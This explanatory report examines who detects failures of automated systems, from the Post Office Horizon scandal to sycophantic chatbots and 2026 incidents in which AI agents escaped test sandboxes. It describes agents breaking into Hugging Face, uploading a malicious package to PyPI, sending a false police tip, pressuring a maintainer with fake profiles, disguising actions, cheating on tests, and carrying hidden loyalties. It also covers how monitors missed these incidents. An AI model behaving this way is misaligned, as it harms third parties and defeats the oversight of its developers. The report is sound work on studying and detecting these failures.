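Postmasters who ran British post office branches used the Horizon software and were also subject to decisions based on it. Fujitsu developed Horizon, and the Post Office deployed it from about September 1999. Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office held postmasters liable for those losses and prosecuted many of them, insisting each time that Horizon's data was reliable.

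The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that some Fujitsu employees had known before the roll-out that Horizon could produce false data. Some Post Office staff, including senior ones, knew or should have known this. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they got the system. So the developer, the deployer and the affected people had all noticed the fault, but in practice the deployer denied it for nearly 20 years.

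A postmaster with an unexplained shortfall of £5,000 could see that something was wrong but not whether the cause was the Horizon software, a dishonest assistant or a mistake at the till. Many recall being told that nobody else was having the problem. That was false, and it made a fault in their own branch seem more likely than a fault in Horizon.

The postmasters formed a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, in 2009. About 555 people joined the court case that followed, and in 2019 the High Court accepted their main arguments. Hundreds of unconnected, previously trusted people are unlikely to have all started stealing after the same software arrived.

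The BBC counts more than 900 sub-postmasters who were wrongly accused. Many others were never taken to court but repaid losses that didn't exist. By mid-2025, the inquiry estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, though it considers the true number of victims almost impossible to establish.

### What broke the isolation

| System | First known complaints or criticism | When officials or courts accepted the fault | Delay |
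|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Television reports from about spring 2015 | State review, late 2016 | At least a year and a half |
| Robodebt | Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 | Government concession, November 2019 | About three years |
| Horizon | Soon after the roll-out began in September 1999 | High Court judgments, 2019 | Nearly 20 years |

In all three scandals, the breakthrough came from people who could compare many cases. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a local station in Michigan ran a year-long series on false accusations. Lawyers, the state auditor and Congressman Sander Levin also took up the issue. British postmasters had their own alliance and the support of several members of Parliament.

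Lawyers collected complaints and also brought court cases, which oblige the other side to respond. The Australian government conceded Amato's case when it had to defend the legal basis for the debt. Journalists are better than lawyers at finding affected people. If a failure has affected one person in 1,000, a report with 100,000 viewers will reach about 100 victims, and those who never suspected the system may recognise their own story.

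These scandals are unusual because they came to light. The victims received bills or criminal charges, which are hard to ignore, and many could show that they had done nothing wrong. By contrast, a job applicant whom a hiring model unfairly rejects gets a polite email and cannot show that they deserved the job.

AI models may also be harder to challenge than MiDAS or Robodebt. Once somebody had worked out the averaging rule, a lawyer could check any client's case against it. A model trained on data may not follow a rule like that, and two people with similar complaints may have been affected by different errors.

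### Third parties see an effect without its source

Third parties notice physical or obvious harm first, such as a collision, a flood of automated messages or a fake video that friends have seen. Organisations can be third parties too, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Third parties are least likely to notice harm that reaches them through another person's decision.

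Chatbots often judge people who aren't in the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Among the most troubling were long exchanges in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Some users ended relationships on that basis.

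The partner in such a case knows that the relationship is over, but probably not that a chatbot recommended ending it after hearing one side. Even if the partner found out, only the user and the developer would have the transcript. The user is unlikely to complain, because they asked for the advice and agreed with it.

### Harms that please the person harmed

Everyone discussed so far would object if they knew what had happened. Flattery is different, because users may like the failure itself.

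Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how readily 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all these posters to be at fault, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

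The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to either approve or disapprove of their actions.

| Compared with people who got a disapproving reply | Imagined disputes | Real disputes |
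|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | Up to 15% higher | About 9% higher |

People who had received the flattering replies also trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whom the AI had contradicted. The harm again falls on a third party, who is less likely to get an apology and won't know why.

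Participants couldn't easily tell flattery from objectivity. In an earlier version of the paper, which included two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people described the flattering and disapproving chatbots as objective at about the same rate.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of being told off. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary assistant, which was a model given no instructions. It compared this assistant with three versions of the same model that were instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly flattering or to be extremely flattering. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the extremely flattering one 8.7%.

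About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But neither flattering version scored detectably better than the ordinary one, and the final emails were about equally good across versions. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest differences.

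*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against alarm about AI sycophancy. The researchers gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an AI model, which offered 63% more arguments for their side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they consulted the AI than if they had no AI to consult. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that they would move further apart.

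When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model even more flattering, its moderating effect shrank, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it. Discounting it may be easier when choosing an investment than when discussing a quarrel with one's sister. The two sets of results are also compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with critical advice, not with no advice.

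People sometimes choose flattery when they can compare chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

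Some users notice a chatbot's flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who found ChatGPT's praise annoying and could no longer trust its evaluations. Other users valued the support, and some reassurance may be what a person in distress needs, so a pleasing answer is a failure only if it misleads.

### When the score goes up because of the failure

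Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could weaken users' own judgment. The most common severe risk was that a conversation could badly distort someone's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When they also counted moderate cases and two other risks, that users would hand moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude, the share was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

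They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken judgment received a thumbs up more often than average.

The ratings differed according to whether users had recognised the harm. Conversations scored above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted. Many of those users said they regretted the message immediately, or that it hadn't sounded like them. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly went on believing in it, so they saw no reason to complain.

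These results have several limits. Another AI model classified the conversations, and people who leave ratings are not typical users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid one. But if users generally noticed and disliked this kind of influence, the ratings should have been lower.

A simple example shows how a satisfaction score can mislead. Suppose 100 people ask for advice about a dispute, and 40 of them are in the wrong. A candid assistant tells all 40, and half of them give it a thumbs down. A flattering assistant tells none of them, and two later realise their mistake and complain. (These numbers are invented.)

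| | Bad answers | Thumbs down | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid assistant | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Flattering assistant | 40 | 2 | 98% |

A developer that looked only at ratings would choose the flattering assistant, much as OpenAI's user tests favoured its sycophantic GPT-4o update. It would be better to ask users again a month later, when some will know how the advice worked out, or to test the assistant on disputes where independent people have already agreed who was at fault. The other party to a user's dispute would be an even better judge of some answers, but has no way to rate them.

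### Public reporting channels

Lawmakers have started to give the public somewhere to report AI failures. New York's RAISE Act requires the state to set up a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of its model.

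Few members of the public could complete such a form. Someone outside the company can't usually know whether it was using the model internally. Even specialists struggle to tell which incidents qualify. LawAI concluded in a commentary that it was far from clear whether the Hugging Face breach triggered the new state reporting laws. The form would be no use to someone wrongly refused credit by a model, because the law deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

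Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for a wider system. In their October memo on the New York law, they argue that:

- reports should come from the whole chain of organisations that deploy a model, because developers can't observe what happens to models whose weights anyone can download;
- the law should judge risk by how much a system does on its own, where people use it and what tools it has, rather than by the computing power that went into training it;
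- reporting should be cheaper, with common standards for reports and for the investigations that follow;
- people who report or investigate should have to document their conflicts of interest.

The first proposal would fill a gap, because when a small company runs a downloaded model, its customers and staff may be the only people who can see it fail. Easier reporting would do less for people who don't suspect the AI than a decision letter that names the automated system and its version and gives a reference number for the stored record.

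A common objection to an open reporting channel is that it would collect too many unhelpful reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that overly broad reporting rules can overwhelm a system with poor data or discourage people from taking part. They recommend starting with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and keeping reports of lesser harms voluntary.

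Noise is less of a problem if someone analyses the reports together. Suppose a regulator gets 5,000 complaints a month about refused credit, spread evenly over 50 lenders, and most are groundless. Each lender averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the complaints are independent. If a faulty update adds 60 justified complaints at one lender, its total rises to 160, six standard deviations above normal. The regulator can see that the lender needs checking without knowing which complaints are justified. It would still have to rule out other causes of the rise, such as a news story or an organised campaign.

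Reports from the public can be useful even though, as critics also point out, the public can't verify causes. Patients can't either, but their reports helped British regulators find possible drug risks. The claimants in Michigan had to get the state to reopen the files, not diagnose MiDAS themselves. The files contained enough to show that most of the findings were wrong. A public channel therefore needs an investigator who can demand the deployer's and developer's records. Without one, complaints could be rejected for years, as they were at the Post Office.

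Even a well-run reporting channel would miss the failures that people enjoy. If a chatbot has persuaded a user that everyone else is to blame, the user will not report it, and the people being blamed don't know there is anything to report. Someone has to search the transcripts to find those cases.

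## Who noticed the AI agent incidents of 2026

A developer discovered several of the most serious known AI incidents of 2026 by searching its transcripts. In these incidents, AI agents went beyond their tasks and reached the systems of unrelated organisations. Some of the companies involved published dated accounts, so we can compare what each party knew and when.

Those who saw a sign of trouble didn't always recognise that AI agents were doing something serious that they shouldn't, or know whose agents they were. In July, OpenAI didn't recognise the danger, although it knew whose agents it was watching. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, recognised the danger without knowing whose agents they were.

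### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in an environment that was supposed to restrict their internet access and keep them apart. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | No response that prevented the later events |
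| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had been using heavily | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and made repairs; the tests resumed on 7 July |
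| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |

OpenAI could easily tell whose agents were responsible, because they were its own and ran on its own servers. The responders on 27 June found the message board, but more than a week later the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. The setting probably also made real warnings harder to recognize, because agents in a test of hacking skills are supposed to behave like attackers, and staff could take a warning for part of the exercise.

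*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had records of all this activity on its own systems but did not detect the attack while it was under way.

### What Hugging Face saw

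OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reports that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face therefore took at most five days from the first break-in to detect it.

Hugging Face, which uses AI models to sort its security alerts, detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This let them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and they concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish.

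Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model in a test that OpenAI was running, but Hugging Face could not tell which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Hugging Face had evidence of what the agents did on its systems, but not of the task they were trying to complete.

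Hugging Face also had trouble using other companies' commercial models to analyse the attack. The models' filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff switched to a downloadable model on their own servers. An affected organisation without the expertise to do this might have had to wait for outside help.

### How the two companies made the link

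On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert of 19 July, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

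OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably involved. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, although California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

The two companies made the link nine days after the first break-in and within a day of comparing evidence. A server name in Hugging Face's records may have meant little to its staff, but OpenAI's staff could recognise it immediately. OpenAI might have found the connection sooner if Hugging Face had sent the main AI developers a private list of such traces on 16 July. This assumes that Hugging Face had found the server name by then and that somebody at OpenAI would have checked the list.

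### Monitoring that OpenAI had not switched on

OpenAI already used AI models to monitor the chain of thought of some agents, mainly those its staff used for coding. It had not applied its current system to the research tests. OpenAI believes that system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI's claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the attack, when it knew what to look for and had improved its methods for finding that kind of behaviour. Anthropic's tests of its own monitors also give some reason for caution. The monitors that relied on the chain of thought would have missed one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

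Staff had already received two alerts and had let the test continue after the first, so an earlier alert would have helped only if they had acted on it. OpenAI has therefore changed how it responds to alerts as well as how it monitors. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. That rule might have made more difference on 27 June than a better monitor, because someone had already seen the problem.

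### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's systems.

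Anthropic took two days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, knew that the tests had an internet connection, which they were not supposed to have. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring or a closer review of the transcripts and network logs could have revealed the problem sooner.

In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had observed unusual activity before 23 July. According to the letter, Anthropic did not address this question when the lawmakers first asked it.

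Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the incidents. They involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six. Anthropic had to search the whole collection, and only the developer and its testing partner could have done so.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything, even though, in the most serious incident, Claude had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Hugging Face did much better, but the attack on it was far more conspicuous, with hundreds of agents taking thousands of actions over a few days, whereas each run in Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent.

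One outside party, PyPI, responded at the time. PyPI is a public library of software for the programming language Python, and Claude uploaded a malicious package to it in one test. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had downloaded and run it. The systems could do this without detecting that an AI model had made the package. But Anthropic did not learn from the removal that its test had reached the internet, nor did the people who had already installed the package learn from it whose software it was.

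### A fourth incident that the first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. According to Anthropic, the July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly. The set contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

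Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the method, because Anthropic designed the search after it knew what they looked like. A transcript with none of the expected signs would not have reached the second stage. Claude also reviewed the behaviour of other Claude models, and it could have misjudged some of the same evidence. METR's investigation could be a more independent check, since its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the incident period. It may also correct Anthropic's interpretation, which Anthropic has already revised once after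 looking more closely at the models' reasoning.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a website to send Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the model left no name or contact details and wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

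Claude agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, so most came after Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests. The State Department had processed none of them when the problem came to light.

Anthropic told each agency involved, which suggests that it recognised the cases first, though an agency may have had doubts about a form before then. Anthropic had the transcripts that showed where the forms came from. The agencies had received the evidence directly, but they had little reason to suspect that an AI model had written an anonymous tip or a half-finished application. A detective might discard the tip as mistaken or malicious without asking whether a person had written it.

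Some of the October cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude rather than from tests (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal tests.

### Agents on a German wiki

A volunteer moderator saw signs of one incident months before its cause became public. OpenAI agents began posting on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, on 24 May. According to Willison's timeline, the moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. In the week from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits while the moderator kept deleting pages.

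The moderator reasonably treated the posts as spam, and deleting them was enough to protect the site, but it didn't lead anyone to the source. The activity dropped to zero on 22 June, and Willison presumes OpenAI had shut the agents down. If so, someone at OpenAI may have noticed a problem by then, or the agents' tests may have ended. A last flurry of edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

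Outside researchers uncovered the activity in late August and reconstructed about 18,000 posts, according to TechSpot. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. On 5 September, after Reuters published its first story, OpenAI publicly confirmed that the agents were its own. Either OpenAI or the researchers could therefore have been the first to link the activity to the company's agents.

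Outsiders could investigate this case because the agents had left their messages on a public website. Others joined in after the researchers described what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding further sites, and Fortune (2026) attributes several discoveries to a group called the Nightingale collective. A volunteer can compare posts on many websites, which the moderator of one website has no reason to do.

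### When an outside evaluator runs the test

A developer has less evidence when another organisation runs its model. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

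That person could see several strangers pushing for the same change but had no obvious way to tell that one AI agent was behind them. The institute was in the best position to investigate because it had run the test. CNN (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer, said publicly that it was working with the evaluators to gather more details.

The research group Epoch AI was affected in a similar case. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not access any private data.

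Either Epoch or Trajectory Labs could have noticed first, because each would normally have part of the evidence. A website's owner can see unusual requests in its logs and ask its staff whether they sent a message. An evaluator has the agents' transcripts and knows which test was running. Epoch's published account names Trajectory Labs, so readers can at least see which organisations were involved. They couldn't learn that from Hugging Face's first disclosure.

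### The cases compared

Each delay in the table runs from the earliest known event to attribution, or to public disclosure if the date of attribution is uncertain.

| Case | First to see | First to recognise | First to attribute | Delay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI saw warning signs about 26 May; Hugging Face saw the intrusion between 13 and 16 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's evidence, on 20 July | 9 days after the first break-in, about 8 weeks after the first warning | A later alert at OpenAI |
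| Anthropic's first three incidents | PyPI's automatic systems saw one malicious package; otherwise probably Anthropic, on 23 July | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, 23–24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's January incident | Probably Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Visa applications and police tip | Uncertain; the agencies had received the forms | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Up to 5 months for the visa applications | Probably Anthropic's own investigation |
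| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | A moderator, on 2 June, as spam | OpenAI or outside researchers, probably in August | OpenAI or outside researchers, probably in August | About 3 months | Outside research, for the public disclosure |
| Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI or Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI or Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI or Trajectory Labs | Less than 2 months | Uncertain |

Developers attributed most of these incidents, but usually only after something prompted them to look. Anthropic, for example, had the transcripts of its January incident for seven months before a request from METR led the company to find it. Anthropic had begun an earlier search because another company admitted to a similar problem. One company's disclosure can therefore lead companies that weren't involved in the original incident to find failures of their own.

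Affected parties were best at noticing incidents when the activity was conspicuous, as at Hugging Face and on the wiki. They could also protect themselves without knowing the cause. Hugging Face rebuilt its systems, PyPI removed a package and the moderator deleted pages. But only the organisation running the agents could stop them at their source, and it first had to learn that they were its own.

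### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table covers only a few cases, and they are closely connected. OpenAI's agents caused two of them, and its July disclosure prompted the search that found Anthropic's first three. Some of the affected parties were also unusually skilled. Hugging Face could run its own AI models to investigate the attack, and Epoch AI is an AI research organisation. A small shop with a website would be much less likely to recognise an AI agent in its logs.

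Most of the incidents happened in tests, where the developer often had every transcript. In ordinary use, a customer may run the agent under a contract that prevents the developer from keeping records, so developers can probably find less than these cases suggest. Agents may also behave this way less often in ordinary use, because the models in the cybersecurity tests ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The developer was often also the deployer in these tests, so they provide little evidence of what an independent deployer would notice.

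The companies supplied most of the dates themselves. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in its report. They also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale, so even the party with the best records may not know everything that happened.

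Other incidents have probably not come to light. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many may turn out to be trivial. But the known cases overrepresent agents that left obvious traces and companies that chose to search for incidents and publish what they found.

Outsiders can see some activity that they can't trace. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on AI agents on the public internet, includes a volunteer's account from October of searches for historical newspapers across five archives, which may have been the work of agents. The volunteer found a pattern but couldn't identify the model or the organisation running it. If agents ran the searches, the developer may hold the transcripts without knowing that anyone has noticed the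 activity.

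## Who could detect subtle misalignment

Hugging Face detected the agents that attacked it because its logs recorded thousands of their actions. A subtly misaligned model tends to pursue something other than what people intended, but each of its outputs looks acceptable on its own, so it may leave no such obvious evidence. The developer seems to be the only party with much chance of detecting the misalignment, because it can look inside the model, read its reasoning and compare millions of answers.

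### Four hard cases

| Case | What the user sees | What the deployer sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes its tests by cheating | Passed tests | Failures later, on inputs that nobody tested | Similar shortcuts across many runs, often with the reasoning behind them |
| Advice tilted slightly towards one outcome | One sensible recommendation | A lopsided total, if it counts recommendations | A lopsided total across all customers, if staff know what to count |
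| Reasoning that excuses a harmful step | The result, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning | The actions in its own logs | The actions and the full reasoning |
| A hidden objective from training | Normal help, except in rare situations | Normal service | Training data and internals that may contain traces of it |

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts any list, and tests it on five lists. A model could write code that recognises those five and returns stored answers. All five tests would pass, but the function would fail on a sixth list. Anyone who reads the code can see the trick, but people use coding agents partly so that they don't have to read it all. A deployer can catch this by hiding some tests from the agent, because stored answers won't pass them.

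The developer can also look for this habit in training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts training episodes in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. These made up between 1.7% and 3.4% of Claude Mythos 5's episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check.

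Biased advice is harder to detect. Suppose a purchasing assistant should recommend two equally good suppliers equally often, but picks one of them 55% of the time. In 100 recommendations, a company would expect about 50 for each, with a standard deviation of 5, so 55 could easily be chance. In 10,000, it would see about 5,500, which is ten standard deviations above the expected 5,000. But someone has to think of counting suppliers, rather than countries or political parties, and has to know that the two are equally good. If nobody agrees on the right answer, even the developer has no baseline.

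In one real case, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way into a harmful step, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public software library. The model first wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's software, then decided it was probably on a simulated internet and carried on. PyPI could see the package, but only someone with the transcript could see that the model had raised the right objection and dismissed it.

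A hidden objective may affect almost no users. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models trained to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views pointing that way. With everyone else, the models acted as ordinary assistants. The few users who saw the behaviour would probably be the least likely to complain.

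### The case that only developers can detect it

The argument has three premises:

1. Single outputs of a subtly misaligned model look acceptable.
2. The telling evidence therefore lies in the model's internals, its training data, its reasoning or its behaviour over many runs.
3. Only developers hold that evidence.

If all three were true, only the developer could detect subtle misalignment. The first is nearly true by definition, because misalignment that is obvious from a single output isn't subtle. But a tendency that usually stays hidden can sometimes produce a blatant act, which a user may see.

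### Users who caught a model misbehaving

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched posts on X for cases of AI scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. They then used AI models to sort the posts.

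| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a deliberately lenient first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

One user, for example, posted that Claude Opus had lied to Google's Gemini because Gemini was refusing to transcribe a video. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a human maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent responded with a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not include anything like this. Shambaugh, who documented the incident, was a third party rather than the agent's user.

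Most of the evidence is weaker than this. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum. That score means scheming is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post may not be credible. The count also includes open disobedience, which isn't scheming by the researchers' own definition because it isn't covert. People can also fake screenshots, and ordinary errors can look like scheming.

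Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. The researchers did not routinely contact the people who had posted. They compare their method to the Yellow Card Scheme, which collects patients' suspicions but likewise cannot confirm each one.

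Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore can't explain the whole increase, but more people using agents might explain much of it.

The collection shows that some users can recognise misaligned behaviour without the developer's help, but not how much they miss, because people don't post about behaviour they don't recognise as misaligned. None of the four hard cases would reliably lead to a post. A programmer might post about answers stored in the code, but the company with the biased purchasing assistant would have nothing visible to share.

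### Measuring rates from outside

Outsiders can produce one of the four kinds of evidence listed in the second premise, which is behaviour over many runs. Anyone who can pay for 10,000 answers could ask the purchasing assistant about the same two suppliers, swap their names in half of the questions and count the results, without needing any customer transcripts.

The security startup Gray Swan measures cheating across 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below include figures from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

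| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent was told to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. The person who gave the instruction would see only that there was plenty of space. The other team would find the file missing, but might blame a colleague.

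Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, so a rate of 4.1% doesn't mean Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on one ordinary task in 24. Comparing models is more informative, because they all faced the same scenarios. But a low score rules out only the kinds of cheating the testers thought to look for.

Detection also depends on how closely testers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 1,518 run records from 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the standard instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

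Earlier audits had found much less. NIST reported cheating in 0.3% of the run records it checked, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in the models, their tools and the thoroughness of the reading could all have contributed. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic had published near-perfect results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, the benchmark that NIST checked, without an audit for cheating. In that case, outsiders looked for cheating when the developer had not reported doing so.

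Asking a model about its behavior can't replace reading the records. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

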